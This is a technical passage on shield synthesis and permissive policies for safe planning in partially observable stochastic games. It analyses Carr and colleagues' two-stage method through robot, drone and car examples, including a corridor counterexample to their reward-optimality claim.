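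Their algorithm can drop more variables than the four steps above can, because it uses the starting state. In one of their examples, an agent can frighten a toy monkey only while music is playing, and it needs the lights on to start the music. If the music is already playing at the start, the algorithm can drop the lights. In a game, this would be sound only if the adversary could not stop the music either.

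Older work on factored MDPs shows how much the starting state can matter. In a manufacturing problem with 31 variables, *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) finds only two that are strictly irrelevant. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) describes a domain with 31 yes-or-no variables. Ruling out what the agent could never reach from the starting state eliminated roughly 10 to 15 of them. Removing whatever then had no effect on the reward left at most $2^8$ of the $2^{31}$ states.

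### The charging robot

For their physical test, Carr and colleagues replaced the helicopter with a small wheeled robot that moves among seven rooms. Three rooms hold targets that represent the rocks, two hold charging stations, and two are passages. At each step the robot can move to a neighbouring room, stay put, check the target in its room with the noisy sensor, sample it, or shut down. Every action carries a one-point penalty. The battery holds at most five units, and every five steps the adversary can choose which charging station works.

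| Variable | Number of values | What influences its next value | Does the robot see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 7 | Room, robot's action | Yes |
| Charge | 6 | Charge, room, live charging point, robot's action | Yes |
| Live charging point | 2 | Live charging point, adversary's choice | Yes |
| Which of three targets are good | 8 | Which targets are good | Only through the noisy sensor |

There are $7\times6\times2\times8=672$ states, not counting the turn. The avoid set depends only on the charge. Step 2 adds the room and the live charging point, because the battery fills only at the live point. A second pass adds no more variables. The robot sees all three variables, so the safety game has $7\times6\times2=84$ states. When the search starts from the reward, it finds the room and the targets, which gives $7\times8=56$ states.

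The room belongs to both parts. The notation $(x^r,x^s)$ puts each variable in one part or the other, so it doesn't allow this overlap, although Carr and colleagues count the room twice in this case. The overlap is harmless, and the two small models have 140 states in total. Each additional target would double the full model's 672 states and the reward model's 56, but leave the safety model's 84 unchanged.

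Applied strictly, the procedure identifies one more variable. The adversary may switch the live point only every five steps, so whether it can switch now depends on how long ago its last opportunity was. The published state doesn't include this. Unless the opportunities coincide with something already in the state, such as a recharge, the safety game needs a five-valued counter, which makes 420 states. Letting the adversary switch at any step would remove the counter, but the adversary could then move the live point away whenever the robot came near, and the robot might have no safe policy left.

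The 56-state model describes the reward correctly as long as the robot may take any action. Once the robot is restricted to safe actions, its options depend on the charge and the live charging point, so a planner has to add those variables back to the state.

### The drone and the car

The delivery drone must collect material at a company's headquarters and take it to a building site in as few steps as possible. It recognises these two places only when it is directly above them. The balloon launches it from a random place, then recalls and relaunches it after the pick-up. The reward depends only on the drone's location.

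When the area in which the two players can see each other is three cells wide, they have nine possible relative positions. One is a collision, so the safety game has 8 states. With a width of seven cells, it has 48. The size of the safety game does not depend on the size of the city, while the reward model grows from 1,729 states on a 5-by-5 grid to 663,229 on a 40-by-40 grid.

Carr and colleagues' printed formula for the drone's avoid set joins "out of sight" and "collided" with "and". No state is both, so the set is empty and every policy would count as safe. The formula should use "or". The 8-state game is exact only if the edge of the map never blocks a move. If a drone that flies against the edge stays where it is, its next relative position depends on its hidden location, and closure fails.

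In the third case, the car is heading to a goal and makes two moves for every move the pedestrian makes. It must obey the traffic lights. At red it can only stop, at yellow it can stop or go straight, and at green it can also turn. It has a camera for the lights, a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances) for the pedestrian's relative position, and a radar for speed.

Carr and colleagues try two safety rules. The first forbids the car from speeding, defined as going straight twice in a row, when the pedestrian is within one space. The second requires the car to keep the pedestrian, who is trying to read its number plate, from being behind it for two turns in a row. On a 3-by-3 grid, the reward model has 26,244 states, while the safety game has 226 for the speeding rule and 1,048 for the number plate rule.

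A rule about two successive turns does not by itself define a set of states. The simplest fix is to add a yes-or-no variable that records whether the pedestrian was behind the car last turn. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) proves that a planner can enforce a rule over $k+1$ successive states by remembering $k$ of them, and that this bound is tight. A planner can therefore enforce a rule over two successive states from the current state alone, without the extra variable, provided it can forbid particular steps between states as well as particular states.

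The lights are harder to handle. They affect the car's next position relative to the pedestrian by limiting what the car can do, and the car cannot see most of them. This does no harm for the speeding rule, because the car can stop at any colour and a stopped car is not speeding. It matters for the number plate rule, because a red light can hold the car in place while the pedestrian walks up behind it, and the light has a positive probability of staying red for two turns. Carr and colleagues name the relative position as the relevant variable for this rule. A safety game built on that variable alone would let the car drive off at any time, so a policy that is safe in that game could be unsafe in the original one.

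### Finding splits automatically

Carr and colleagues found their splits by hand. They left automatic methods to future work, suggesting learning the structure from data or using influence diagrams, graphs of how decisions and uncertain quantities affect one another. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability*, a 2025 follow-up by Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, mentions separating fuel from collisions as one way to divide a model. Its method instead divides the set of states, for example by cutting a grid into four quadrants.

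*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that computes the safe actions for systems with continuous motion and lets the user leave variables out of the computation. In its bouncing-ball example, the user can omit a cost counter and a clock that always reads zero when the player acts. The tool holds each omitted variable at its initial value and never examines its other values. Brorholt and colleagues warn that the result may be unsound if an omitted variable matters.

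Other work assumes the separation or derives it from the structure of the problem. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (2026) assumes that each agent's state changes separately and that agents affect one another only through rewards. *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023) models the defense of a computer network in which each node belongs to exactly one workflow. Observations, transitions and payoffs separate by workflow, so the game splits into independent smaller games. The charging robot's two parts are not independent, because a single move changes the room in both.

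A program could run the four-step search on any model that lists its variables and their influences. Choosing the variables is harder to automate. In the drone example, the search finds no split unless someone thinks to subtract one location from the other and use the relative position as a variable.

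## Computing every safe action

The split produces a small game in which both players see everything, and a simple search of that game finds every safe action. In this section, $S$, $B$ and $P$ stand for the states, the avoid set and the transition probabilities of the small game.

### Removing states until nothing changes

A state outside the avoid set can still be hopeless. If the charging robot is three moves from the live charging point with two units of charge left, its battery isn't empty yet, but it will be before the robot gets there. The algorithm works backwards from the avoid set, crossing off states as the proof about blind adversaries crossed off belief supports:

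1. Start with all the states outside $B$.
2. Remove each agent state in which every action has some chance of leading out of the set.
3. Remove each adversary state in which at least one action has some chance of leading out of the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a pass removes nothing.

To write this as a formula, let $\mathrm{supp}\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be the set of states that have positive probability after action $a$ in state $s$. For any set of states $X$, define

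$$\mathrm{Pre}(X)=\{s\in S_1:\exists a\in A_1,\ \mathrm{supp}\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\subseteq X\}\,\cup\,\{s\in S_2:\forall a\in A_2,\ \mathrm{supp}\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\subseteq X\}.$$

These are the states from which the agent can be certain that the next state is in $X$. The algorithm computes

$$W_0=S\setminus B,\qquad W_{k+1}=W_k\cap\mathrm{Pre}(W_k),$$

and stops when $W_{k+1}=W_k$. The final set $W$ is the winning region.

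Almost-sure safety in a stochastic game is the same as safety in a game without chance, where the adversary also chooses the random outcomes (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026, *Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*).

If a state remains after $k$ passes, the agent can guarantee $k$ more safe turns from it, counting both players' turns. As with belief supports, the agent can stay safe forever from exactly the states that are never removed, so it can guarantee safety if and only if every possible starting state is in $W$.

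Rechecking the whole game on every pass could take up to $|S|$ passes. A faster program keeps a count of the remaining actions in each agent state. When it removes a state, it looks only at the transitions leading into that state. It deletes each agent action that could lead there, and removes an agent state when its count reaches zero. It removes an adversary state as soon as one of its actions could lead to a removed state. The program handles each transition at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of transitions. For games without chance, where each action has one outcome, *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives the bound as the number of states times the number of actions.

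### The distance game solved

In the distance game, each player can change the distance by at most one cell a turn, and it has to stay between 1 and 4. The first pass removes the two states in which the vehicle is about to move at distance 1, where it could hit the robot, or at distance 4, where it could break contact. At distance 2 or 3, none of the vehicle's moves ends the game. The second pass removes nothing, because the robot can reach 2 or 3 from every distance between 1 and 4. The winning region has six states, and the robot has to end each of its turns at distance 2 or 3.

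| Distance at the robot's turn | Safe moves | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Increase | Stay, decrease |
| 2 | Stay, increase | Decrease |
| 3 | Decrease, stay | Increase |
| 4 | Decrease | Stay, increase |

Now suppose that the vehicle can move up to two cells a turn and the allowed range widens to distances 1 to 5. The robot has to end its turn at distance 3, because the vehicle could get from 2 to 0 or from 4 to 6. The robot can reach 3 only from 2, 3 or 4, so distances 1 and 5 are lost. But a vehicle at distance 3 can move to 1 or 5, so ending a turn at 3 isn't safe either. The winning region shrinks from five distances to three and then to none.

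Widening the window of safe distances doesn't help if the vehicle can change the distance by more than the robot can. Suppose the robot can change it by up to $u$ cells and the vehicle by up to $v$, and that $n$ consecutive distances are still in the set at the robot's turn. The robot must end its turn at least $v$ cells inside either end, which leaves $n-2v$ places to stop. It can reach those from at most $n-2v+2u$ distances. If $v>u$, each round of removal therefore shrinks the set by at least $2(v-u)$ distances, and any finite window eventually becomes empty. With $u=1$ and $v=2$, a window of 100 distances is empty after 49 rounds, and the vehicle can force a failure within 49 of its turns from any starting distance.

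If the vehicle is no faster than the robot, a window of $2v+1$ distances is enough to last forever. The original game has $v=1$, so three distances would have been enough. In Carr and colleagues' street example, the car is the faster player.

The same calculation applies to the delivery drone in two dimensions. Suppose the balloon may move one cell in any of four directions each turn. If the window is three cells wide, the drone is always next to the edge of the window, so the balloon can always move out of sight and no policy is safe. In a window five cells wide, the drone can end its turns safely at the four positions diagonally next to the balloon. Carr and colleagues report a solution for the three-cell window, so their balloon presumably moves less freely.

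### Why there is one largest permissive policy

A permissive policy gives the agent a set of allowed actions in each state, instead of a single action. The winning region yields one directly:

$$\omega(s)=\{a\in A_1:\mathrm{supp}\,P(\cdot\mid s,a)\subseteq W\}\qquad\text{for each agent state } s\in W.$$

The agent can choose among these actions by any method. It can choose at random, follow its beliefs about the hidden variables or switch methods partway through. Every action in $\omega(s)$ leads to a state in $W$, and every agent state in $W$ has at least one such action, so the agent always has a safe choice.

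The policy $\omega$ also includes every action that a surely safe policy can use, because any action outside $\omega(s)$ could take the play out of $W$, and from there the agent can no longer guarantee safety. According to a classical result cited by Cano Córdoba, a safety game the agent can win has exactly one largest permissive policy, and this policy needs no memory.

It follows that one can combine safe policies, with some care. Take two policies for the distance game:

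- One always ends its turn at distance 3. It increases the distance at 2, stays at 3 and decreases it at 4. It never finds itself at distance 1, so its rule for that distance could be anything, for example "decrease".
- The other always ends its turn at distance 2. It increases the distance at 1, stays at 2 and decreases it at 3. It never finds itself at distance 4.

Merging the two complete rules would be unsafe, because the robot could follow the second policy to distance 2, see the vehicle close in to 1, and then follow the first policy's rule into a collision. If each policy lists only the distances it can encounter, the merged rule is safe, and here it matches the table of safe moves above exactly.

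Other objectives don't combine in this way. Suppose the agent only has to perform some action once, at any time. Every finite delay is acceptable, but a rule that always permits one more delay also permits the agent never to act. Cano Córdoba uses an example of this kind to show that a least restrictive rule may not exist. A single largest permissive policy also does not always exist once some risk is allowed, because choices that are each within the risk limit can exceed it together.

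Safety is therefore convenient to deal with first. In a fully observed game, the agent may have to meet other requirements too, such as reaching several targets with probability one. Graf and colleagues prove that it can meet these together with the safety requirement exactly when it can meet them in the game restricted to the winning region.

### The integer programme

Carr and colleagues compute their permissive policy with a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. They follow the method in *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015), which covers stochastic games where both players see everything.

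The programme has a variable $y_{s,a}$ for each action in each agent state. It equals 1 if the policy allows the action and 0 if not. Removing an action costs a penalty $\psi(s,a)>0$, which the designer can make larger for more important actions. Dräger and colleagues state the programme for a minimum expected reward. Rewritten for a limit $p$ on the probability of entering the avoid set from a starting state $s_0$, it is

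$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_{s\in S_1}\sum_{a\in A_1}(1-y_{s,a})\,\psi(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & x_{s_0}\le p,\\
& \sum_{a}y_{s,a}\ge 1 && s\in S_1,\\
& x_s=1 && s\in B,\\
& x_s\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'}-(1-y_{s,a}) && s\in S_1,\ a\in A_1,\\
& x_s\ge\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,x_{s'} && s\in S_2,\ a\in A_2.
\end{aligned}
$$

The variable $x_s$ lies between 0 and 1 and is an upper bound on the probability of entering $B$ from $s$ when the adversary's moves and the agent's choices among the allowed actions are the worst possible. The second constraint leaves the agent at least one action everywhere. In the fourth constraint, the last term is zero for an allowed action, so $x_s$ must be at least the risk that follows the action. If the policy removes the action, the right-hand side is at most zero and the constraint has no effect. Certain safety corresponds to $p=0$.

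The version for a minimum reward needs three more sets of variables. Its inequalities point the other way, so a state in a loop that earns nothing could satisfy them with a value that the agent never receives. The extra variables prevent this by requiring progress towards a real reward. The version for an upper limit on risk does not need them, because a loop can only make the bound $x_s$ too high, which is harmless.

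When safety must be certain, the programme can return less than the largest permissive policy. Suppose the robot in the distance game starts at distance 3 and the penalty for each removed action is 1. The largest permissive policy removes six moves. The policy under which the robot always ends its turn at distance 3 also removes six, two each at distances 2, 3 and 4. It removes none at distance 1, because the robot never gets there and the programme doesn't require safety in states that the play can't reach. The penalties are equal, so the solver may return either policy.

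In other games, the smaller policy has a strictly lower total penalty. For example, a door may lead to a room where the agent would have to avoid three dangerous actions. Blocking the door adds one penalty and blocking the three actions adds three, so the programme blocks the door, even though the agent could go through it safely.

This matters for Carr and colleagues' method, since the agent may lose reward if the permissive policy leaves out a safe action. They say that their policy contains every safe choice but don't give their constraints. Requiring $x_s=0$ at every state in the winning region, not just at the start, would guarantee that it does. Every allowed action in the region would then have to lead back into the region, and the optimal solution would remove only the unsafe actions. But writing these constraints requires computing the winning region first, and the region already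 determines which actions are safe.

The iteration is therefore enough for certain safety. The programme is useful for threshold safety or a limit on expected cost, where the sizes of the probabilities or costs matter. In one example from Dräger and colleagues, a robot moves among four locations while a second robot may get in its way. If the expected number of moves must be at most 5, the best permissive policy blocks one action, moving north at one location. If the limit is 16, it blocks nothing. The iteration can't distinguish these two cases because its result depends only on which outcomes are possible.

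This generality makes the problem much harder. Dräger and colleagues prove that finding a permissive policy with at most a given penalty is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit. However, the solver produces successively better solutions, each of which satisfies the required property. A designer who is short of time can stop early with a safe policy that may block more actions than necessary.

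Carr and colleagues' games are small enough that this doesn't matter. Their solver took 0.08 seconds on the 8-state drone game, 0.12 seconds on the 84-state charging robot game and 5.31 seconds on the 1,048-state game of the car and its number plate.

### Blocking an action or correcting it

A shield enforces a permissive policy while the agent runs. Cano Córdoba traces the idea to 2015 work by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues on enforcing rules in systems that react to their environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues then applied it to agents that learn by trial and error, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Their shield can be used without knowing how the learning algorithm works. In their experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better. The main drawback is that someone must supply at least an approximate model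 of which actions are unsafe and when.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses:

- A **pre-shield** gives the agent the set $\omega(s)$, and the agent picks from it.
- A **post-shield** lets the agent propose any action $a$. It passes $a$ on if $a\in\omega(s)$ and otherwise substitutes the action $\chi(s)$ of some fixed safe policy $\chi$.

At distance 1 in the distance game, a pre-shield offers the robot only "increase". A post-shield lets the robot propose "stay" and replaces it with "increase". At distance 2, if the robot proposes "decrease", the post-shield can substitute either "stay" or "increase", and the designer has to decide which.

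Safety alone is an easy standard, since a shield could meet it by ignoring the agent and always carrying out the same safe policy. Cano Córdoba therefore also compares how often shields interfere. A shield interferes with an agent in a given situation if it would block or replace an action that the agent might otherwise take. The best shield is safe and, for every agent, interferes only where every other safe shield would also interfere. He proves that such a shield exists for every safety game that the agent can win. The best pre-shield is the largest permissive policy. The best post-shield uses the same policy to decide when to replace an action, and can take the replacement from any safe policy.

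This definition corrects a 2017 definition that would have required a shield to permit every play that never enters the avoid set. Suppose the robot stays at distance 4 and the vehicle happens to come closer. The play has not entered the avoid set, but the shield still has to block the robot's move, because the vehicle could have moved away.

The guarantee also depends on the agent seeing the safety variables in time. Cano Córdoba extends shields to agents that receive their observations late. Suppose the robot learns each distance one round late but remembers its own last move. When it has to move, it doesn't know the vehicle's latest move, so three consecutive distances are possible. Whatever the robot does, three distances remain possible at the end of its turn, and they can't all be 2 or 3, so the 1-to-4 window has no safe policy. In a 1-to-5 window, the robot can safely end its turns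 at 2, 3 or 4, and it can always move so that the middle possibility is 3. If it knows the starting distance, it can do this forever. An agent that never learns the exact distance needs a shield that works on belief supports.

Carr and colleagues use a pre-shield, which deletes unsafe actions from the model before planning begins. In their experiment, the live charging point was three moves away from one of the targets, too far to get there and back on a full charge. The permissive policy therefore blocked the last move towards that target, so the planner could calculate that setting out in that direction would gain nothing. A robot with a post-shield that its planner didn't account for might have set out anyway, reached the room before the target and had to turn back, losing a point for every move.

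## Planning for reward within the safe actions

Once the unsafe actions are gone, the agent can turn to reward. Carr and colleagues plan for it in three steps:

1. In every agent state of the original game, delete each action that the permissive policy $\omega$ does not allow there. The result is the restricted game $G_\omega$.
2. Drop the adversary's variable $y$ and the turn, which leaves a POMDP.
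3. Give the POMDP to a standard solver, and let the agent follow the resulting policy in the game.

The POMDP is far easier to solve than the game because it has no adversary. No algorithm can find the best infinite-horizon policy for every POMDP, but approximate solvers find near-optimal policies for problems with millions of states. Carr and colleagues claim that any reward-maximal policy for this POMDP is both safe and reward-maximal in the original game. Such a policy is safe in the game, but the claim that it is also reward-maximal there needs a condition they do not state.

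### What the two proofs establish

Every agent policy in $G_\omega$ is safe, because no allowed action can lead out of the winning region. Safety therefore does not depend on how well the policy is planned, provided that the agent chooses an action allowed by $\omega$ at every turn.

Carr and colleagues prove that for every policy of the projected POMDP, there is a policy in the game with the same expected reward. Let $b$ be the agent's belief over the states of the game, and let $b'$ be its belief over $x$ alone, found by summing the probabilities of all states that share the same $x$. In the game, an agent with belief $b$ chooses its actions with the probabilities that the POMDP policy prescribes for $b'$. The reward depends only on $x$ and the agent's action, and under the reward separability assumption the adversary can change only $y$, so no adversary policy can make the reward in the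 game differ from the reward in the POMDP.

This shows that the agent can achieve the POMDP's optimum. A claim of maximality also requires that no policy in the game does better, which the published proof sketch doesn't cover but a short argument can show. Against an adversary whose moves ignore $x$, the values of $y$ give the agent no information about the reward. A policy that reacts to them therefore amounts to a randomised policy for the POMDP, which cannot exceed the optimum. So no policy in the game can guarantee more than the POMDP's optimum.

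The word "guarantee" matters here. The adversary in these games sees which rocks are good. A rover could make the left charging point live whenever the first rock is good, and a helicopter that knew about this habit would earn more than the POMDP's optimum. "Reward-maximal" therefore has to mean the largest reward that the agent can count on whatever the adversary does:

$$V^*=\sup_{\sigma\ \text{safe}}\ \inf_{\tau}\ E^{\sigma,\tau}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^tR_t\Big].$$

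### A corridor that can close

The argument so far covers the original game, with all its actions. The method, however, applies the theorem to $G_\omega$, where the allowed actions depend on $y$. The projection removes $y$, so the POMDP cannot express that an action is allowed for one value of $y$ and forbidden for another. The copying step then fails, because the POMDP policy may prescribe an action that $\omega$ forbids at that moment.

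A small game shows how much this can cost. It is worked out from the published definitions and does not come from a published refutation. An agent stands at a junction with two options:

- It can take a plain route, which pays 5 and ends the task.
- It can enter a corridor that has no way back. From the corridor it can wait, or cross a doorway, which pays 10 and ends the task one step later.

The adversary's variable $y$ is either "near" or "far", and the adversary sets it freely on each of its turns. The bad state occurs when the agent is in the doorway and the adversary is near immediately after the agent's move. The example satisfies both separability assumptions because the adversary changes only $y$, the agent changes only its own position, the reward depends only on that position and the agent's action, and the agent sees everything that matters for safety. Nothing is hidden here, but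 the example would work equally well if the prize were hidden and had equal probability of being 20 or 0.

In the corridor, $\omega$ allows waiting at any time and crossing only while the adversary is far. It allows every action at the junction, since an agent in the corridor can always stay safe by waiting. Dropping $y$ leaves a POMDP with four positions, where crossing is always available in the corridor. Its solver compares rewards of 10 and 5 and chooses the corridor. The next table gives the resulting undiscounted reward.

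| What the adversary does | Corridor | Plain route |
|---|---|---|
| Stays far | 10 | 5 |
| Tosses a fair coin each turn | 10, after one wait on average | 5 |
| Stays near | 0 | 5 |

If the adversary stays near, the agent waits forever. It is safe but earns nothing, although it could have guaranteed itself 5. The loss can be arbitrarily large. With prizes of 1,000 and 999, for example, the agent would give up a guaranteed 999. An agent that ignored $\omega$ and followed the POMDP policy exactly would collect its 10 but collide, so the POMDP policy cannot be both safe and reward-maximal here.

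The permissive policy does not cause the problem. Like the one in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), it includes every safe policy, and the plain route was always allowed.

*Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, a 2015 forerunner of the two-stage method, relies on the same property to search for the best strategy among those a permissive strategy allows. The loss comes entirely from the projection that follows.

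In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) compute a shield on a small safety model but train the agent for reward on the full model, so the agent encounters every blocked action during training. They call a shield optimal if, for every safe policy, the shield permits some policy that does at least as well, up to a small error, against every adversary. Their proof that the shield is optimal requires each history in the safety model to correspond to a single history in the full model. The corridor game's shield is optimal by this definition because it permits every safe policy, but the two-stage method still picks the wrong policy.

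### When the claim holds

The claim still holds if the permissive policy does not depend on $y$. The restricted game then satisfies the reward separability assumption, so the theorem applies to it. The charging robot's permissive policy would meet this condition if both charging stations were in the same room, because it would no longer matter which one was live. The planner would still have to keep the robot's charge in the POMDP, since the allowed moves also depend on it.

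A weaker condition is enough. The permissive policy may depend on $y$, as long as it never blocks the best plan, whatever the adversary does. Two POMDPs help to check this. Let $y$ range over the values for which the state is in the winning region at the agent's turn, and define

$$\mathrm{Some}(x)=\bigcup_{y}\omega(x^s,y),\qquad \mathrm{Every}(x)=\bigcap_{y}\omega(x^s,y).$$

The generous POMDP offers the agent every action in $\mathrm{Some}(x)$, and the cautious one offers only those in $\mathrm{Every}(x)$. If $V_{\text{some}}$ and $V_{\text{every}}$ are their best values, then

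$$V_{\text{every}}\le V^*\le V_{\text{some}}.$$

The left inequality holds because $\omega$ never blocks a cautious plan, so the agent can carry it out against any adversary. The right one holds because every action of a safe policy is in $\mathrm{Some}(x)$ and, against an adversary that ignores $x$, $y$ gives the agent no information about the reward. If the two bounds are equal, the projection loses no value. In the corridor game the bounds are 5 and 10, and the true value is 5.

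The cautious POMDP often has no actions. In the distance game, for example, no move is safe at every distance. The generous POMDP for that game forbids nothing, because each of the three moves is safe at some distance. The delivery drone has much the same problem, because its safe moves depend on where the balloon is.

### Two repairs

One fix is to keep $y$ in the model and plan for the worst case. In the corridor game, the planner would then take the plain route, because an adversary can hold the value of the corridor at 0. The drawback is that planning for reward again requires solving a game.

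That game is closely related to the robust POMDP, in which an opponent chooses the transition probabilities from a given set. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* that robust POMDPs and partially observable games can be converted into each other so that strategies correspond and the distribution of the reward is preserved up to a constant factor. For discounted rewards, an algorithm can approximate the worst-case value to any precision, but none can decide in every case whether the value exceeds a given threshold. If the agent sees the state, the threshold question is decidable and lies in NP ∩ coNP. Ordinary POMDPs already have undecidable problems of this sort, so the repair doesn't introduce undecidability, and its main drawbacks are more states and fewer mature solvers.

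*Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives a practical method that alternates between two steps. It computes a finite-memory policy for one POMDP from the set, then finds the POMDP in the set that is worst for that policy and plans again for that POMDP. In the corridor game, it might begin with an adversary that tosses a coin and choose the corridor. The worst case for that plan is an adversary that stays near, so the next plan would be the plain route.

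The corridor game doesn't quite fit their model, which requires every possible transition to have probability above zero. Under that rule, an adversary cannot stay near with certainty, so an agent with no discounting would eventually get through the doorway. Latha and colleagues' sets allow zero probabilities and can represent the adversary exactly.

Their evaluation step is also useful with the original two-stage method. For a fixed finite-memory policy, dynamic programming finds the lowest reward the adversary can force on the agent. A designer could compute this number for the POMDP policy with its blocked actions replaced, and report it instead of the POMDP's value.

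The other repair is to claim only safety and present the POMDP's value as an estimate. A later paper by three of the same authors does something close to this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) put a shield on a learning agent in a POMDP with no adversary, and note that obeying the safety condition "may induce a sub-optimal reward". The agent learns with the shield on, so its rewards already reflect any loss from the blocked actions. Neither this paper nor the one on pessimistic planning is intended to correct the 2021 theorem.

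### The experiments

Carr and colleagues computed policies for the drone, the car and the charging robot on an 8-core machine with 12 GB of memory, limiting each run to 100,000 seconds (almost 28 hours). They used the model checker Storm to solve the POMDPs and the optimiser Gurobi to find the permissive policies. For the drone, the value is the expected number of steps, so lower is better, and the same presumably holds for the car. For the robot, the value is the expected reward in points.

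| Case | Safety game (states) | POMDP (states) | Value | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 5×5 grid, window 3 | 8 | 1,729 | 12.35 | 151 |
| Drone, 5×5 grid, window 4 | 15 | 1,729 | 12.35 | 151 |
| Drone, 15×15 grid, window 5 | 24 | 37,065 | 42.04 | 823 |
| Drone, 25×25 grid, window 7 | 48 | 165,529 | 62.90 | 3,078 |
| Drone, 40×40 grid, window 7 | 48 | 663,229 | 103.83 | 25,302 |
| Charging robot | 84 | 56 | 14.96 | 1.4 |
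| Car, 3×3 grid, number plate rule | 1,048 | 26,244 | 6.42 | 356 |
| Car, 3×3 grid, speeding rule | 226 | 26,244 | 6.42 | 351 |
| Car, 4×4 grid, speeding rule | 226 | 262,144 | 10.38 | 5,034 |

Ensuring safety takes almost none of the computing time. On the largest drone problem, computing the permissive policy took 0.81 seconds, while the POMDP step took seven hours. The drone's POMDP grows roughly with the cube of the grid's side. The number of cells grows only with the square of the side, so the drone's state must record something else too, which Carr and colleagues don't list.

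The repeated values in the table are relevant to the gap in the theorem. On the 5×5 grid, the drone's POMDP has the same size, value and running time, to the hundredth of a second, for both windows. The car's POMDP also has the same size, value and running time under two quite different safety rules. Two separate runs are unlikely to take exactly the same time, so each pair of results probably comes from a single run. This would be expected if the projection forbids nothing, as with the generous POMDP of the distance game. The values would then be those of an agent with no safety rule.

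Carr and colleagues also ran the car's policy in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Under the speeding rule, the permissive policy often stopped the car from going straight through an intersection, which forced it onto "more uncertain routes". The restriction therefore rules out the best plan, so the condition needed for the optimality claim fails in this case. They don't report how many steps the detour added.

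In the physical test, Carr and colleagues ran a precomputed policy on the wheeled robot, a TurtleBot 3, with simulated target readings. In one scene, the robot returns from a target room with one unit of charge left, and the permissive policy allows only the move to the live charging station. The 56-state POMDP cannot represent this restriction because it leaves out the charge and the live station. Including both would give the 672 states of the full model, and planning for the worst case might well have been feasible at that size. The test shows that a real robot can run such a policy, but they report no average score from repeated runs to compare with the predicted 14.96.

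### The comparison with a random adversary

As a baseline, Carr and colleagues replaced the adversary with one that picks its actions uniformly at random. The game then becomes a single large POMDP, which they solved without the permissive policy.

| Case | Baseline states | Baseline value | Baseline time (s) | Two-stage value | Two-stage time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 5×5, window 3 | 5,450 | 26.11 | 403 | 12.35 | 151 |
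| Drone, 15×15, window 5 | 503,930 | 67.12 | 6,943 | 42.04 | 823 |
| Drone, 25×25, window 7 | Not reported | None | Timed out | 62.90 | 3,078 |
| Car, 3×3, number plate rule | 944,784 | None | Timed out | 6.42 | 356 |

The two-stage method was about three to eight times faster than the baseline on the problems both finished, and it finished two that the baseline could not. This is good evidence that splitting the state saves time, but weak evidence about the quality of the policies.

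The drone's values are odd because the baseline needs about twice as many steps as the restricted agent on the small grid. The baseline agent isn't restricted by the permissive policy and faces a balloon that moves at random, so it has more options and an easier opponent, and its best plan should need no more steps. Carr and colleagues don't explain this. An approximate solver might account for part of it, or the baseline may have had to respect the balloon's window in some other way, as the label on its row in their results suggests. In that case, 26.11 would be close to the true number of steps needed to fly safely, because requiring safety against a random adversary rules out exactly the same policies as requiring it against the worst one, and 12.35 would be the number needed with no safety rule.

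A random adversary is also a poor test of how well a planner earns reward. In the corridor game it lets the agent through after one wait on average, so a planner that walked into the trap would look better than one that avoided it. Exposing the problem would require an adversary that tries to keep the reward low, and Carr and colleagues did not test against one.

They also did not compare their method with a solver for the full game, saying their models were too large. But they report that general methods can handle some games with up to a million states, and the smallest drone problem had 5,450 states even with the balloon included. Computing the worst-case value for that problem would have shown how far 12.35 is from the reward the drone can guarantee.

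## When the agent cannot see how close the danger is

The two-stage method needs an agent that sees its safety variables exactly, which real instruments often don't allow. A battery gauge drifts, a range finder misjudges distances, and a robot may be unsure which side of a stairwell it is on. When a variable that decides safety is hidden, no projection can drop the hidden part, and the agent has to choose actions for the whole set of states it cannot rule out.

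### A game played on sets of states

Let $U$ be the agent's belief support at its turn. Its action $a$ turns $U$ into $V$, the set of states that could follow. The adversary's unseen move widens this to $V'$, which allows for every action the adversary has. The next observation $z$ narrows it to $U_z$:

$$V=\bigcup_{s\in U}\mathrm{supp}\,P(\cdot\mid s,a),\qquad V'=\bigcup_{t\in V}\,\bigcup_{a'\in A_2}\mathrm{supp}\,P(\cdot\mid t,a'),\qquad U_z=\{s\in V':O_1(z\mid s)>0\}.$$

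The supports are the positions of a new game. The agent picks $a$, and an opponent that represents both the adversary and chance picks any $z$ for which $U_z$ is not empty. Both players can see the position, because it depends only on what the agent has done and observed. The crossing-off procedure from the proof about blind adversaries solves this game. The agent may take any action that keeps it out of the avoid set and leads to a surviving support whichever $z$ the opponent picks.

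An action has to be safe in every state that fits the agent's history, because the agent could be in any of them. An agent may be 99.9% sure that the stairwell is on its left, but if the stairwell could be on its right, a step to the right could end in a fall. A policy that must be safe with certainty therefore cannot take that step.

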